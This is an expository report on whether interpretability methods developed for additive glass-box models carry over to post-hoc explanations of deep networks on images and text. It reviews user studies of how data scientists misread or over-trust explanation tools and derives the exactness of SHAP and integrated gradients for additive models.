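# Whether explanation methods transfer from glass-box models to deep networks and richer data

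## Glass-box models, deep networks and the explanations each can give

Machine-learning models turn inputs into predictions. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk of death from test results, or label a photograph "fire engine". People who build these models or act on their predictions often want to know what a given prediction is based on. The field that studies this question is called interpretability or explainable AI, and it has two main approaches. One is to use a glass-box model, such as a linear model or a short decision tree, whose structure shows how each input contributes to a prediction. The other is to train whatever model predicts best, very often a deep neural network, and then apply a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its predictions. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) still treats the two as contrasting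 paradigms.

Glass-box models are used mostly on tables, where each row is a person or a house and each column has a name, such as age or floor area. Deep networks are the main models used for images, text and sound. They pass an input through many layers of arithmetic, with weights learned in training. Researchers know a fair amount about how explanations behave and how people use them when the data is in tables, but it is unclear how much of that holds for a network that classifies X-rays.

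### Reading an additive model

The most useful glass-box model for this comparison is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) recounts. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected value of the quantity the model predicts, and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve showing how much one feature adds to the sum at each of its values. The choice of link function g depends on the task. For a model that predicts an amount, g can leave the number unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g turns a probability into log odds, so the contributions add up on the log-odds scale and the model converts the total back into a probability. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear model.

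Suppose a GAM predicts yearly income in thousands of dollars from three features, with a constant of 42. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 30: −9 | 30 to 49: +3 | 50 and over: +5 |
| Years of schooling | under 12: −8 | 12 to 15: −2 | 16 or more: +10 |
| Hours worked a week | under 30: −12 | 30 to 44: +1 | 45 or more: +7 |

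For a 52-year-old with 16 years of schooling who works 25 hours a week, the prediction is 42 + 5 + 10 − 12 = 45, or $45,000. Those four numbers are the whole calculation, so the explanation leaves nothing out. The table also shows that if this person worked 40 hours, the prediction would rise by 13, to 58, and that the same change would add 13 for anybody else. The plus and minus signs have a fixed meaning because the software usually centres the curves. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), a tool for editing GAMs by hand, shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and a positive score then means "more than average".

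An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM whose curves are built from many small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation, which is part of a free Microsoft software package. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the training procedure. The program sorts each continuous feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. It then grows a shallow tree that can split on only one feature, such as age, and multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate such as 0.01. The next tree can split only on another feature, such as schooling, and trains on the residuals, the error that remains after the age tree. The program continues through the features in this way and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Because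 each tree uses a single feature, all the age trees can be added together into one age curve at the end. Each tree makes only a small change before the program moves to the next feature, so the order of the features matters little. When two features carry overlapping information, this also keeps the model from attributing their whole shared effect to whichever comes first.

A sum of one-feature curves cannot represent an interaction, an effect that depends on two features jointly. EBMs therefore usually add a few pairwise terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a person can read as a heat map. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) first built the best model they could from single features, then ranked all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could account for, and kept the top few. As of 2023 the software's default was ten pairs, according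 to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives the same formula and ranking method, which is called FAST. Pairs make the model somewhat harder to read. If the income model gains a term that adds 4 for people who are 50 or over and work 45 hours or more, moving from 40 hours to 50 adds 6 for a younger worker and 10 for an older one. A reader who looks only at the curve for hours will miss the extra 4 for the older worker.

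On tabular data, EBMs are readable with little loss of accuracy. Nori and colleagues compared models on a standard census dataset, where the task is to identify people with high incomes. They reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.928 for both an EBM and LightGBM, a large ensemble of boosted trees that nobody could read, and 0.907 for logistic regression. In the 2021 experiments, however, LightGBM beat the EBM on more than half of the datasets when neither model was trained with privacy protection.

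### The asthma term

The standard example of why it helps to be able to read a model comes from hospital data. Caruana and colleagues describe a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

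The project's researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have fixed that one fault, for example by retraining without the asthma column, but they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody would find until patients were harmed, so they used logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms on 9,847 of these pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time it was visible as one of the model's 56 graphs. They could fix it by deleting the term or redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The model's AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five models they compared, so they had not given up accuracy to get readable graphs. The graphs also showed patterns the earlier project had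 missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk too, probably for similar reasons. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patients had recorded values in that range; the records coded every normal heart rate as zero.

The case supports a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it. Reading the model exposed the pattern, but only knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics could show that it was dangerous, and it was dangerous only for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of lecture slides, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who are interested in how patients actually fare, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The graphs also describe the model exactly but don't show causes, and adding or removing a column and retraining will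 change some of the other curves. Size is a further limit. The same researchers built a second model, for hospital readmission, with 4,456 terms, and instead of going through them all, they showed the six that mattered most for each of three patients.

### Four ways to explain a network after training

A deep network has no set of curves to plot. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," but that a complex model has to be explained with a simpler approximation. Most post-hoc methods approximate the model for one prediction at a time and return a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to that prediction.

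*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's predictions by querying it, without access to its internals. To explain why a classifier put a document in a certain category, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing only a handful of words a non-zero weight. These word weights serve as the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f on the altered copies, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. Because the fit is local, g describes f near this document and may be wrong elsewhere.

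SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. It starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, and supposes that the features become known one after another. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

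M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. In the income model without its pairwise term, the order of the features makes no difference, and SHAP reproduces the numbers in the table, provided the calculation treats the features as independent. The order does matter for the extra 4 given to older people who work long hours. If the starting point is a person who is not older and does not work long hours, whichever of the two features comes second is credited with all 4, so each gets 2 on average. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that write a prediction as a sum of such scores, only this rule has three properties they regard as desirable. Two of these are that the scores add up to the prediction and that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes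 to depend on it more. The exact calculation involves every subset of the features, so in practice SHAP software approximates it.

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, which gives an image I the class score wᵀI + b, so the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient w = ∂S/∂I, the rate at which the class score S changes as each pixel changes. The map plots the size of the gradient at each pixel, which takes one backward pass to compute. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels, and gives a coarser map of the regions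 that count towards a class.

Plain gradients can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, though it accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a reference input x′, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from it to the actual input x:

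IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, this gives x the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the reference.

All four methods describe one prediction of a complicated model in the form that a linear or additive model has for every input. They can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function min(x₁, x₂), a reference input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because the smaller value sets the minimum, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. The researchers call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness proofs, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

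Post-hoc methods have nevertheless exposed flaws much like the asthma term. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The words that drove one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. LIME revealed this flaw without a glass-box model, but only by explaining a message in which the flaw appeared, whereas the asthma graph applied to every patient at once.

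### What changes with images, text and sound

A column such as "age" has a meaning on its own, but the brightness of one pixel, or the air pressure at one instant of a recording, means almost nothing alone. A word's sense can also change with its neighbours. These inputs are numerous too, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, more than twice the number of terms in the readmission model. Nobody could use a list of 10,000 pixel scores as an explanation, even if every score were accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about additive models with hundreds or thousands of active features.

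An explanation has to use units that people can recognize, and these may not be the units the network uses. For images, LIME uses super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and greys out a random selection of them in each altered copy. For text, it uses whole words, even when the classifier runs on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the choice of units can make a true explanation impossible. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can show that the tint is the reason, because it covers all of them.

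Removing a feature is also less straightforward in an image than in a table. LIME and SHAP both compare the input with versions that lack some of its features. In a table, one can remove a person's age by averaging over other people's ages. A photograph with grey holes in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and the network's output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether a bad-looking result came from the damage to the image, a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method. This problem hardly arises with a GAM, because the attributions can be checked against the correct contributions.

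The most fundamental difference is that a deep network builds its own features. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) developed a way to display which inputs activate a given feature map, one of the grids of activity inside an image network. Selvaraju and colleagues chose a late layer for Grad-CAM because they expected its units to respond to features such as object parts. The prediction depends on these internal features, which have no labels. A heat map over the pixels shows where the evidence is in the picture, but not which feature the network detected there. For example, a bright patch on a dog's head could come from a network that responds to ears or one that responds to a collar.

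### Faithfulness, understanding and reliance

Whether explanations "transfer" from glass-box models to deep networks is therefore several questions, and they can have different answers.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A GAM's curves are faithful because they are the computation, whereas an explanation of a network has to be shown to be faithful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high, mainly because she doubts that such explanations are faithful.

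Human understanding here refers to what people can do after seeing an explanation. One common measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. A faithful explanation can fail to help people do this, as the 10,000 pixel scores would, and an unfaithful one can leave them confident in a mistaken idea of how the model works.

Following older research on automation, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, distinguish trust, a person's stated or felt confidence in a model or tool, from reliance, which is behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do. For example, someone who values a house at $100,000, sees a model's estimate of $140,000 and settles on $130,000 has moved three quarters of the way towards the model. Studies have often conflated trust and reliance.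 Scharowski and colleagues describe one experiment that defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and another that took it from a survey scale. But the two can differ. In one older experiment, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found a gap between what people report and what they do across several studies.

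Relying more on a model is good only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and an explanation will increase it if it makes people agree with the model more often whether the model is right or wrong. Misuse here means drawing a conclusion that the explanation tool cannot support, usually by taking its output at face value. For example, a reader might take the asthma graph as proof that asthma protects the lungs. (Research on automation often uses "misuse" for over-reliance in general.) People can misuse even a perfectly faithful explanation, so proving that an explanation is faithful does not show how people will act on it.

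In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use a GAM and SHAP. The study used a single table of census data and did not focus on images or other richer data, so it remained unclear whether the findings hold for deep networks.

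## How data scientists use explanation tools in practice

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong in their ordinary work with models. They sorted the answers into six kinds of problem. Five concern the data: missing values filled in badly, data that changes over time, one category entered under several names, two columns that hold the same information, and numbers cut into arbitrary bands. The sixth is the difficulty of improving a model from a handful of its errors. The researchers then built all six problems into a test and watched eleven people in similar jobs work through it.

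### A table with planted faults

Kaur and colleagues used the Adult Income dataset, a public table based on the 1994 US census that labels whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. To plant the missing-values fault, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the table. Data scientists often fill gaps with an average, but here only high earners had gaps, so the trained model predicted a sudden jump in income at exactly 38. The jump was easy to see on the plot for age, and the study tested whether participants would ask why it was there.

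Each participant received a notebook (a page that mixes text, charts and runnable code) with the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one randomly chosen explanation tool. Six people used a GAM and five used SHAP. Both tools showed a ranking of features over the whole dataset (a global explanation), a plot for each feature, and what each feature contributed to one person's prediction (a local explanation). Participants then answered ten questions, six of which touched on the planted problems. Under the lenient marking, any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, counted as finding the problem.

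| Problem | Form it took in the test | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Education both as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours cut at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Change over time | A question about using the 1994 model on current data | 10 of 11 |
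| Too few examples | A request to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The 2.5 average overstates how much the tools helped, because most of the successes came from the last two rows, and a data scientist can suspect that a model trained on 1994 incomes is out of date without an explanation tool. The eleven participants found the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

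Their remarks show how they missed the rest. One GAM user read the spike at 38 correctly and then accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test, which agreed with the plot about age, and concluded "All's good!" with a confidence of 7. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to agree. Both tools were correct that the model treated 38 as a special age. The users misused them, in the sense introduced above, by taking a true description of the model as evidence that the model was sound.

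Several participants also trusted the tools because other people used them. One said of SHAP that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who did not fully understand SHAP values, assumed that the software displayed them for a reason. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of their tool. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and eventually asked whether it was an interpretability tool at all.

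### Scrambled explanations

Eleven people are too few for comparing tools, so Kaur and colleagues put the same data, models and plots into an online survey. After removing junk responses, they had 197 respondents with machine-learning experience. Respondents could not explore the data themselves, but saw the results of commands that participants in the first study had often run. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 46 to 51 people. Two groups saw GAM plots, one normal and one scrambled, and the other two saw SHAP plots, split the same way. For the scrambled versions, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the global and local explanations so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. If the mere presence of a chart reassured people, the scrambled plots would reassure them as much as the normal ones.

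People who saw scrambled plots were somewhat less confident that the model was reasonable, and among them GAM users were more doubtful than SHAP users. With or without scrambling, GAM users also did better on four multiple-choice questions about reading the plots, felt surer that they understood them and reported less mental effort.

Even so, readiness to deploy the model did not differ between the groups. Only 18.3 per cent of participants gave a low rating, and another 14.2 per cent were neutral. People who saw scrambled plots also rated the explanations as no less reasonable. Few participants in any group wrote that they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. The danger here was that people would approve a faulty model as a whole, whereas laboratory experiments on over-reliance usually test whether people follow a model's wrong advice in a single case.

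In their written answers, participants made up stories to fit whatever the chart showed, which may explain why they accepted nonsensical explanations. One person in the scrambled SHAP group went through a local explanation feature by feature, from college education to a civilian spouse, and decided that it "makes actual sense". Another, looking at genuine SHAP plots, approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit. Such stories are easy to make up with income data because almost anyone can think of a reason for almost any feature to matter.

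Many participants did not understand what the explanations showed. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the score axis of a local explanation meant, and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the true label. For the single-feature plots, 1.9 per cent were accurate. The tutorials explained the scores, but few participants seem to have absorbed this. A GAM's curves are exact, but they are of limited use to a reader who does not know what the vertical axis measures.

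People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These results were exploratory, and some of the relationships were weak, such as the correlation of −0.17 between experience and finding the explanations reasonable.

The GAM's advantage over SHAP is hard to interpret because the two groups were looking at different models. Kaur and colleagues wanted to apply SHAP to the GAM, but the software was too slow on it, so they applied it to LightGBM instead. The two models were about equally accurate (0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for LightGBM), but LightGBM can be harder to describe because it can contain many interactions. When it does, two people of the same age can have different SHAP scores for age, so the plot shows a cloud of points where a GAM's plot shows a single line. The chart designs differed too, and one SHAP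 user asked whether they needed calipers to read the size of a contribution off the local chart. Because the groups differed in model, explanation method and chart, the comparison cannot show that a glass-box model is easier to understand than a post-hoc explanation of the same model. It is also relevant that two of the researchers, Nori and Jenkins, introduced the GAM software.

Kaur and colleagues also note that they could not be sure a notebook or a survey was realistic enough, and that people might behave differently over months of use. They found it hard to tell whether participants understood a chart's scores or only grasped the chart in general. The most important limit for this report is that the dataset was a table. Every participant already knew what age and marital status were and could have noticed that something was odd about the age 38, which nobody could do with a single pixel.

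### Quicker and less accurate with a tool

Neither the observation nor the survey had a group without a tool, so they could not show whether the tools helped or did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners the income data, again with the false 38-year-olds and the duplicated education column, and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One question was what the model had predicted for a certain person and why.

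Two groups had the static plots of a GAM or of SHAP. Two more had interactive tools built on the same methods, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. The fifth had an ordinary notebook with no built-in explanations. Earlier work gave some reason to expect interaction to help. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues designed an interactive display for GAMs and used it to study how professional data scientists interpret models. They found that people interpret models for different reasons and adapt explanations to their audience, often trading completeness against simplicity. Participants also asked to use the display in their own work.

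| Condition | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in tool | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (GAM) | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (SHAP) | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

People with any of the four tools were much faster than people without one, but got fewer answers right. Their scores also overstate how well they did, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct and random guessing would have scored 40 per cent on average. The GAM had an advantage in the earlier survey, but here it did not differ significantly from SHAP on any of these measures, possibly because the questions were harder than reading values off a chart.

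Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality. People have limited time and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough, which psychologists and economists call satisficing. The wrong options were designed to detect this. Some matched whatever stood out most on the chart, and others matched a common belief about income, such as that people who have never married earn less. Users of static plots often chose the options that matched what stood out. They also found their tools easy to use and believed they had understood everything quickly. The interactive tools did not make people look harder. Users complained of too many colours, words and switches, and some fell back on what they already believed. One of them wrote, "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses".

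The group with no built-in tool read more documentation and wrote more code. They were less confident in their answers, and across the whole experiment lower confidence was associated with higher accuracy. Machine learning experience did not affect how readily people satisficed, but those who had spent more hours using explanation tools were slightly less likely to pick the answer that only looked right on the chart.

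The group without a tool still had access to explanations. Their notebook included code for ranking the features, and a hint for one question displayed the same chart that the other groups saw. They used about three of the five hints on average, compared with about one and a half among people with static plots. The experiment therefore mostly compares ready-made charts with charts that people had to work to get, so it would be too strong to conclude that explanations make people worse at understanding models. Participants also received the same $25 gift card whether they answered quickly or carefully. Time and effort are only indirect signs of satisficing, as the researchers acknowledge.

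*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found the opposite in a study where some participants saw only the model's predictions. It recreated the missing-values fault for crowd workers, and those who saw SHAP or GAM explanations detected it more often than those who saw LIME explanations or only the predictions. An explanation can therefore help people find a fault that is visible on the chart, but it may also lead them to stop investigating too early.

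### The same exercise at a bank

In a Dutch master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the observation with different data and data scientists at the bank ING, and got noticeably different results. Four data scientists gave interviews, and ten took part in the main exercise, half using SHAP and half a GAM. Baghele avoided the income table because participants might know it from the tools' own tutorials, and instead used a public dataset of applicants for home equity credit. For 10 per cent of the good borrowers in it, the values for the average age of accounts on their credit file were set to the mean, 78 months, which produced a spike like the one at age 38.

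Nine of the ten participants noticed the spike, compared with four of eleven in the American study. They did no better on the subtler faults. One noticed the duplicated categories, two the redundant columns and one the arbitrary bands. But they were much less willing to use the model, rating their readiness to deploy it at an average of 2.85 on a scale of 1 to 7. Their reasons included the model's low accuracy, unclear explanations and the lack of information about how the features were correlated. Several wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the patterns made sense, a check that would have caught the asthma problem. None cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it.

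Baghele found signs of misuse in three participants and of disuse in five, but in this thesis "disuse" includes people who noticed something odd and moved on. One GAM user asked, "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" and then gave the highest ratings for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Kaur and colleagues called similar behavior misuse, so the two studies' findings are more alike than their labels. With ten and eleven participants, the studies are too small to explain why they differed in how often people noticed the spike. The difference might come from the plots, the data or the habits of people who work with credit risk. Still, the thesis is evidence against treating uncritical acceptance as a fixed trait of data scientists.

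### When two explanations disagree

Kaur and colleagues gave each person one tool, but people at work often have several, which may give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all regularly used post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores could not be compared, because the methods calculate them differently. They used "disagreement" to mean that the methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One person had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

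The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations Eₐ and E_b have in common:

feature agreement = |top-k(Eₐ) ∩ top-k(E_b)| / k

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position. Suppose one method lists debt, income and age as the three main reasons for refusing a loan, and another lists income, debt and postcode. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. Another measure, rank correlation, compares the whole ordering and runs from −1 to 1.

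Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. On a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high the other tended to rank low. Feature agreement, which compared each method's top five features, was better, but any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit table with 20 features.

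The text model sorted news items by topic, with each word as a feature. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. The researchers point out that agreement was lower for text than for tabular data partly because 40 words can be ordered in many more ways than seven columns.

On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored whole patches of a picture, higher than for tables or text. The patches came from existing outlines of the objects in the photographs, and there were probably few to rank in each picture. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, their correlation was 0.001, essentially zero. Moving from tables to images does not simply make disagreement worse, because whether two methods appear to agree can depend on the unit chosen for scoring.

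Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correctly calculated, because they may measure different things, as plain gradients and integrated gradients do. They can also agree without being right. Practitioners, however, read all of the scores as measures of what mattered. The methods disagreed on logistic regression, a glass-box model, and disagreed about as much or more on a neural network. Logistic regression is the only one of the two where people can resolve the disagreement by reading the weights.

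Krishna and colleagues showed 25 others, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants table and asked which they preferred. Participants chose the SHAP version in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In about another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME or SHAP is what one uses for tables. Choosing by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults, because it favours unsurprising explanations. A doctor who expected asthma to raise the risk of death would have rejected the explanation that correctly described the pneumonia model.

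The study's most quoted result is that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. This figure comes from 14 people who had met the problem at work, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five did not know what to do and two suggested measuring faithfulness. They made their choices about a seven-column table, so although the study measured disagreement on images and text, it did not observe how anyone resolves it there.

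*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, and lets the developer set how much. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both describe the model poorly, so practitioners would still need to check separately whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

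### People who explain language and image models

Researchers have rarely observed practitioners explaining image or language models in the course of their work. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the planted-fault exercise on such models, apart from experiments in which teams audit a language model for a hidden flaw. The closest studies address somewhat different questions. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues had ten data scientists think aloud while choosing between image-captioning models, but the participants used a tool that the researchers had designed around their own theory of how people make sense of a model. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a randomized comparison of two interactive tools for teaching people how language models generate text. It examines what people learn, how well they judge their own understanding and what they try when they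 can write their own prompts. Its participants were non-experts, so it provides little evidence about professional habits.

Most of the other evidence is self-reported by practitioners. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, ten of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Their tools were familiar from work on tabular data. Eight people used some form of SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven of the 15 said that their methods did not meet their needs. They found these methods slow, memory-intensive and infeasible on large language models. Most of the uses described in the interviews were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching résumés to jobs, where a word can be treated like a column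 in a table.

The interviews also showed that an engineer who explains a model of medical texts may not know enough medicine to judge whether the highlighted words make sense, and may then ignore the explanation. The income table did not pose this difficulty. Interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful above all, but they had no agreed way to measure faithfulness and no correct explanations to compare against. Most often, they used explanations to justify predictions to users and clients. One consultant spoke of the need to "reassure the clients by providing models that can explain their decisions". Someone who wants to justify predictions has less reason to look for a spike at 38 than someone who is debugging. Dhaini and colleagues warn that 15 interviews, mostly with people who answered an invitation, cannot represent the whole field.

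Broader surveys also suggest that practitioners want explanation tools more than they use them. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training, although such tools already existed and respondents rarely used them. The researchers suspected that the tools did not fit the problems or that people did not know about them. *Position* (2026) reports on 43 researchers and practitioners in explainable AI. Nine used only interpretable models, and none of those nine reported a quantitative measure of explanation quality, which they needed less because they had no post-hoc explanations to check.

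By 2026, "explanation" had often come to mean text that a language model writes about its own answer. *ExCritique* (2026) began with interviews of nine practitioners and researchers about how they judge such text, including explanations by models that handle images. Three had never had to judge the quality of explanations and drew on their experience with translations or summaries. Skill in reading plots doesn't help in judging such text, and people may accept fluent prose even more easily than a tidy chart.

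The practitioners in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) described using heat maps to check whether an image classifier relies on a sensible part of the picture. All of them had caught cases where it did not, and they treated these as a warning that the network would fail on unfamiliar images. One thought that relying on the right part of the picture mattered more than getting the best possible test score. These practitioners used explanations more actively than most of the participants with the income table did. But their check depends on the heat map being faithful, and a map that highlights the right object can satisfy a viewer just as a plausible story about income did.

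## What can be proved when an additive model gives way to a deep network

For additive models, a proof is enough to show that SHAP and integrated gradients are faithful, because both return the contributions that the model adds up. The proofs use additivity at one step, and that step fails in a deep network.

### Why explanations of additive models are exact

Take an additive model f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ). The usual version of SHAP holds the known features at their values in the input and draws the others from the data, ignoring any link between the two groups. Researchers call this version interventional. If S is the set of known features, the expected prediction is

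v(S) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) over known features + Σ E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)] over the others

When feature i becomes known, its term moves from the second sum to the first and everything else cancels:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so averaging over the possible orders leaves it unchanged. The score is therefore the height of the shape function at this input minus its average height. If the software has centred the curves, the average is zero and the SHAP score is the value plotted on the graph.

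Integrated gradients works out similarly. In an additive model, the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ is the slope fᵢ′(xᵢ), whatever the other features are. Adding up that slope on the way from the reference value x′ᵢ to xᵢ gives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ fᵢ′(x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)) dα = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

This is the same curve measured from a different zero point. But the curve must have a usable slope. An EBM's curves are step functions, flat between jumps, so a program that added up their gradients would return zero for every feature.

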